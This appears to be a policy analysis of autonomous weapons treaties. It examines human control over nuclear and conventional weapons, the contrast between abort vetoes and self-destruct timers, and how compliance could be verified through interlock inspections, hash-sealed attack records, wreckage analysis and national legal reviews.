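The protocol on blinding lasers shows that the CCW's consensus rule does not always prevent a ban on a weapon that major powers are developing. But those powers gave up little. Armies could keep lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that such lasers cause incidentally. Being unable to blind enemy soldiers also threatens a state's survival less than being unable to stop a missile fired at one of its ships.

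It is too late for a general veto to follow this model, since armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles and radars. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people fits the model better, because most armies do not yet rely on such weapons.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

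The statement is short and not legally binding. It covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the systems that detect an incoming attack or advise a president how to respond. A leader with six minutes to respond to a software report of 200 missiles would still have made the decision, just as the officers reviewing targets in Minab did. The statement also does not mention permissive action links or any other technical means of ensuring that only a person can give the order.

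In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, people keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems for those weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them voted against it (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

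These votes do not show that the six want machines to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The six may have objected to the resolution's wording. It covers whole communications systems, parts of which have run automatically for decades, and it presents human control as a temporary measure until disarmament, when the nuclear powers resist outside pressure to disarm. The six may also not want the Assembly to make any demands about their most secret systems.

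The vote is discouraging in one respect for a treaty on conventional weapons, because governments preferred making a promise in their own words to accepting a demand from other states, even on nuclear launch. That is the easiest case for requiring human approval, since the decision is rare, the stakes are enormous, and hardly anyone argues in public for automating it. But France and Britain were not among the six states that voted against the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons that same day, so they do not resist every text about human control.

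### Why a veto is harder to require than a timer

A mine's safeguard is usually a timer, which works without a radio or judgement. The table compares when each safeguard acts and what people must do for it to work.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting mine under the 1907 rule | Within an hour after control ends | Nothing |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Up to 30 days after laying, with a back-up by 120 days | Nothing |
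| Submunition exempt from the cluster munition ban | After it has failed to find a target | Nothing |
| Munition fired by a person, outside the Ottawa ban | Before each explosion | Decide to fire |
| Abort on a loitering munition | During the attack | Watch, recognise a mistake and send a command in time |

The timers mostly disable a weapon once its owner has no further use for it. A torpedo that has missed cannot sink its target, and a minefield left over from an earlier battle may obstruct the army that laid it. In the Gulf War, some American commanders were reluctant to use mines because their own troops might have to cross the area. Self-destruction helps the army that laid the mines as well as civilians. A veto would stop a weapon that is still useful, so the army would sometimes lose a lawful target.

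That difference may help explain which states joined each treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan accepted timers under Amended Protocol II, but all six stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, which would have deprived them of a weapon during the fighting. The stricter Ottawa Convention still attracted 56 more parties than the protocol, so strictness puts off the states with the largest arsenals rather than states in general.

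A veto is also harder to make reliable. A back-up makes a mine less likely to stay dangerous, but an abort fails if any step fails, from the link to the munition's response. An abort would match the protocol's standard of one failure in 1,000 if each of the four steps in the earlier calculation failed only about once in 4,000 attempts. A receiver or an interlock might achieve that, but an operator who misjudges one vehicle in ten fails far too often.

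A treaty could still borrow the protocol's method for the parts that engineers can test. It could set a maximum rate at which the munition fails to respond to an abort command under jamming, and another for failures of the timer that disarms the munition after it loses contact. Operators would need different standards, such as limits on their workload and checks using planted test cases.

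## Whether compliance could be checked

Failure rates and workload limits would mean little if other governments could not check whether an army kept to them. Checking is harder for a human veto than for most rules on weapons. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be just a setting on an otherwise remotely operated weapon. Two loitering munitions can have the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead, and differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval before the dive.

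A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check than a required veto, because inspectors can see a gun or a bomb bay. But according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. To check for a veto, inspectors would have to read the control software, which armies would refuse to allow. Even if armies agreed and inspectors found a working veto, an army could load different software the next day.

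Doubts about verification can block a treaty in the United States, where ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They were a major point of contention when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, though Altmann adds that opponents of arms control sometimes use such doubts as a pretext. He also quotes a US commission on AI that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

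### Three separate questions

Outsiders would want to know whether a weapon has an override, whether the override works in combat, and whether a person really used it in a given attack. Evidence on one of these questions is little help in answering the others. The people who approved the Minab strike could have stopped it, so an inspection of their equipment would have found nothing wrong.

| Question | What inspectors could examine | How it could still go wrong |
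|---|---|---|
| Does the override exist? | The receiver and interlock in munitions picked at random from a depot | The army hides other munitions, or alters these later |
| Does it work in combat? | Practice attacks that operators try to abort under jamming | The enemy jams in a way that the test did not include |
| Did a person use it? | Records of that particular attack | The operator pressed the button without looking |

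The first question is the easiest to answer, provided the override is a physical part. Inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

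Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement, because researchers cannot yet examine a model and prove how it will behave. That is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what a model may decide. A veto rule can partly avoid it by requiring a physical interlock on the warhead, which inspectors could test without seeing the army's targeting code.

Inspectors would not need to open every munition. If 5% of an army's declared munitions lacked the interlock, a random sample of 60 would include at least one without it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Sampling would not detect munitions that the army had not declared.

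A state could demonstrate the override during an exercise, with inspectors choosing the munition and the moment to abort. Altmann wants states to accept base inspections and observers at manoeuvres, as European states do under the Vienna Document. An army would probably resist revealing exactly how much jamming its link can survive, since an enemy could use the figure to build a better jammer. Inspectors might have to settle for a pass-or-fail test of whether the link survives an agreed level of jamming.

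The test conditions matter as much as the result, as the American mines in Kuwait showed. In September 2026 the chair of the GGE on LAWS dropped the word "variable" from a clause on test environments. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned that the change would allow tests in a few environments unlike those where armies use the weapons. The speaker suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. That wording would mean testing a munition's abort function in hills and under jamming if the army expects to fight in those conditions.

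Recent research on verifying AI agreements is of limited use here because most of it concerns large models in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method for checking that a particular model produced a particular output, which took 803 seconds per output for a language model with 13 billion parameters. An army might use such a method to show that it had run approved software, since the software in a munition is usually much smaller and the army could do the calculation after the attack. But it would still have to prove separately that a person had approved the strike.

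Fujimoto and Benz propose research into monitoring the computing power behind military AI. Such monitoring might reveal a large training programme, but matching images to a target profile takes little computing power, whether or not the munition waits for human approval.

### A sealed record of each attack

Inspections and tests cannot establish what happened in a particular attack. In 2013 two physicists who belong to ICRAC proposed a way to find out afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would have the army keep a full record of each attack while an international body held a short code that exposes any later change. With the additions Altmann made in 2024, it works like this:

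1. While the operator selects a target and orders the attack, the control station records what she sees, her hands on the controls, her commands, and the identities of the operator and her commander.
2. A device at the control station calculates a fingerprint of this record, known as a hash, and stores it with the time. The designers call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public.
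3. The control station sends the fingerprint to the weapon. A second glass box there stores it, along with the time at which the weapon fired.
4. The army keeps the full record. The international body collects only the fingerprints and times, either during inspections or over a secure link.
5. Months later, the body chooses some attacks at random, or because someone has raised doubts, and asks for the full records.
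6. It calculates each fingerprint again. If the result matches the one it already holds, nobody has altered the record in the meantime.

A toy version shows how a fingerprint works. Suppose an operator approved target 3 at 14:02:07. Write this as the digits 1, 4, 0, 2, 0, 7, 3, multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and add the results:

*1×1 + 4×2 + 0×3 + 2×4 + 0×5 + 7×6 + 3×7 = 80*

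The army deposits the record's fingerprint, 80, and keeps the record itself. Suppose the munition struck at 14:01:50, before anyone had approved the attack, and an officer later changes the approval time to 14:01:07 to hide this. The altered record's fingerprint is 76, so the inquiry knows someone tampered with it. A spy who steals the number 80 cannot tell which target it refers to, because many records add up to 80.

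That is also why the toy version is too weak for real use. An approval of the same target at 14:10:17 also gives 80, so a forger could substitute one record for the other. A common modern fingerprint has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the whole database would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the fingerprints, but the times stored with them could show how many attacks each control station had ordered and when. An army at war might want to encrypt the times or delay handing them over.

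A matching fingerprint proves that the record is unchanged, but the record may have been misleading from the start. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. The record also could not rule out that an operator approved an attack by habit, but it would show how long the operator looked at each image. Investigators would need that information to settle a dispute like the one over the 20-second reviews in Gaza.

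The scheme works better for a rule that an operator must approve each attack than for a rule that an operator must be able to abort it. If approval is required, every lawful attack leaves a recorded command, and an attack without one is a violation. An abort rule is harder to check because an operator who watches carefully and sees no reason to intervene sends no command, and neither does an operator who has left the room. To show that it had complied, the army would have to record the whole flight, including whether the link was working and whether anyone was watching.

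Loitering munitions are also hard to check because they destroy their glass boxes on impact. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before impact, but a jammed munition cannot do that. The international body could partly make up for this by counting munitions. If an army had 1,000 registered munitions in January and 700 in June, it would have to account for the missing 300 with records of attacks, training flights or losses.

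Gubrud and Altmann would require defensive guns that may fire automatically to wait for a human decision until safety compels them to fire. A log of when the gun detected each missile and when it fired would show whether it had waited. Altmann says researchers still need to work out how to include such guns and to study systematically how states might cheat. He expects the scheme to cost little, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

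### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

Investigators may also find evidence without the army's cooperation. Both sides in Ukraine lose enormous numbers of drones, and Kallenborn suggests examining the wrecks for flight logs, images and components. A drone with no receiver for commands probably operated autonomously, and under an abort rule the missing receiver would itself be a violation. He considers the lack of a chip designed for AI strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but finding one proves little, because a drone that needs human approval may use such a chip for terminal guidance.

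A weapon's behaviour is weaker evidence of whether an operator approved its attack. A weapon that reacts within a fraction of a second probably did so without approval, and hundreds of drones that adapt to events together are unlikely to have one operator each. But Kallenborn notes that drones following preloaded routes can look similar. Neither clue would help with a single munition that circles for ten minutes before attacking a lorry, since an operator could have approved the attack at any time.

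Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The enemy often recovers the wreck and has a motive to misrepresent it, so a treaty body would need its own laboratory or a neutral one. In the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. A deposited record could have helped settle whether anyone had approved the attacks.

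### National reviews and investigations

Governments carry out the main existing check themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. When drafting the protocol, some governments wanted an international body to make this determination, but the idea attracted little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

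If a treaty required a veto, each state's weapons reviewers would have to reject any munition without one before the army bought it. They can read the source code and question the engineers, which foreign inspectors usually cannot do, but they work for the government that wants the weapon. SIPRI (2017) found that very few states were known to have a formal review procedure, and that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives no concrete guidance on setting one up. Ukraine's delegate told the GGE in September that some parties to the protocol still have no procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones.

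Reviews also have to cover updates, or an army could get a weapon approved and then remove the veto. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Britain preferred "material" changes, which its delegate considered a more familiar term to reviewers. Either wording should cover an update that lets a munition attack without human approval, but the state making the update would decide whether it qualified.

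Governments can make their legal reviews more credible by showing one another how they conduct them. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts presented their national practices at a meeting Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025. Britain told the GGE that such voluntary exchanges can build international confidence. The exchanges help a government that wants to improve its reviews, but they do not let others check the result of a review for a particular munition.

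Investigations after an incident have the same weakness. The December draft required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would have left room for outside investigators. But the chair shortened the paragraph on 3 September and said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the new version no longer interfered in internal matters. Outsiders may learn little from an internal investigation. The Pentagon, for example, has not published the findings of its Minab inquiry.

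The speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific institute also proposed that states keep operational logs sufficient to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. This would have been a modest first step towards Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. The logs would have preserved the evidence, but without a deposited fingerprint, outsiders could not have told whether someone had edited a log before releasing it.

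### Inspectors or reputation

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the usual model for strict verification. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The system does not catch everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

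The convention also lets a member demand an inspection of another member at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has ever used this power. One likely reason is that such a demand amounts to a public accusation. A body checking attack records should therefore choose most of the records at random, so that a request implies no suspicion.

Humanitarian treaties on mines and cluster munitions rely more on members' own reports, consultation and publicity. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which campaign groups produce, as in effect the independent verifier of those treaties. It can do this because mines leave physical evidence, and any new anti-personnel mine that a deminer finds is a weapon the treaty bans. Someone who survives a drone strike has no way of knowing whether anybody approved it.

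*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 treaties with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that adversaries accept inspectors when both sides have much to lose from undetected cheating.

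Their figures describe what treaties provide for, not whether states obey them. States have regularly respected the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, although neither ban has compliance measures. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification either, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Expanding bullets offer an army little advantage, but Soviet leaders apparently thought germ weapons might offer more. A veto on each attack is closer to the case of germ weapons, because an army whose communications are jammed could gain a lot by dropping the veto.

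A veto rule would therefore need parts of both models. Inspectors could count munitions and check interlocks roughly as they check declared chemical stocks, though the weapons would remain lawful and in service. Checking whether people used the veto would depend on attack records and on the damage to a state's reputation if it refused to produce them. A treaty could increase that damage by treating a missing record as evidence against the state, unless the state could show that the enemy had destroyed the equipment.

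### Secrecy, sudden removal and homemade drones

Governments are likely to object first to sharing secrets. When the GGE was about to adopt its 2026 report, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. The sealed records contain neither, so they meet this objection. But a full record shows what the operator's sensors could see and how the army chose its targets. Altmann would delay disclosing the full record until the information no longer affected the fighting, probably no more than about a year. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, so some records would still be sensitive after a year.

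Gubrud and Altmann suggest letting the state reveal only selected details. The army could make this possible by depositing a separate fingerprint for each part of the record. It could then release the approval command and the image of the target while keeping the radio data secret. A single fingerprint for the whole record would not work, because blacking out part of the video would change the fingerprint.

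Wartime removal of the approval step is a harder problem. A government could comply for years and then send an update that turns the step off in all its weapons. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state could hardly conceal. That argument is somewhat weaker now because armies openly develop target recognition for terminal guidance and for software that suggests targets to an operator, and a munition that attacks without approval can use much of the same technology.

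A physical interlock would slow the change. If one technician could open and convert ten munitions a day, 20 technicians would need 50 days to convert 10,000, and other governments might notice, particularly if inspectors had sealed the casings. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect routine inspections and national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. But a few hundred converted munitions could go unnoticed and still kill many civilians.

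Armed groups would not register their drones. Kallenborn points out that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills and that hobbyists have built automatic paintball turrets at home. The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them too. Armenia asked the GGE to address the diversion of autonomous systems to unintended users, but the draft of 3 September did not address it.

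IHL already binds armed groups that are parties to a conflict, but no inspector could visit their workshops. A treaty could reduce their supply of more capable weapons by forbidding members to transfer munitions without an interlock and by requiring them to prosecute people who remove one. Investigators can trace some components from wrecks to the seller. None of this would stop a group that buys a hobby drone and writes its own software. But a state army has far more munitions than most armed groups, so a rule that only states obeyed could still prevent many unsupervised attacks.

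### Whether an uncheckable rule is worth having

A rule that outsiders can only partly check still affects governments that intend to obey the law. Their armies would buy munitions with interlocks, train operators to use them and write the veto into their orders. Gubrud and Altmann would also legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations. Insiders sometimes talk, as six Israeli officers did when they described the Lavender system to a journalist. Under a treaty, accounts like theirs could prompt a formal request for records.

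Cheating mainly harms the cheater's honest enemies, and it harms them most if the treaty requires approval for every attack, because jamming then stops only their munitions. A state gains less by cheating if the treaty instead requires a working abort and lets a munition complete an approved attack after losing contact. States can therefore accept weaker verification for an abort requirement than for a strict approval requirement, even though an abort is harder to verify from records.

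A veto that nobody can verify could also make civilians less safe. A commander might send munitions over a busy road because an operator is supposedly watching each one, when nobody is. Limits on the area, time and number of attacks should therefore apply even where the treaty requires a veto. Inspectors can check some of these limits directly, for example by testing whether a munition's battery lasts only 20 minutes.

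Governments could start keeping sealed records before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the records' digital fingerprints as a confidence-building measure. A state accused of an unsupervised strike could then publish its record and ask the intermediary to confirm that nobody had altered it.
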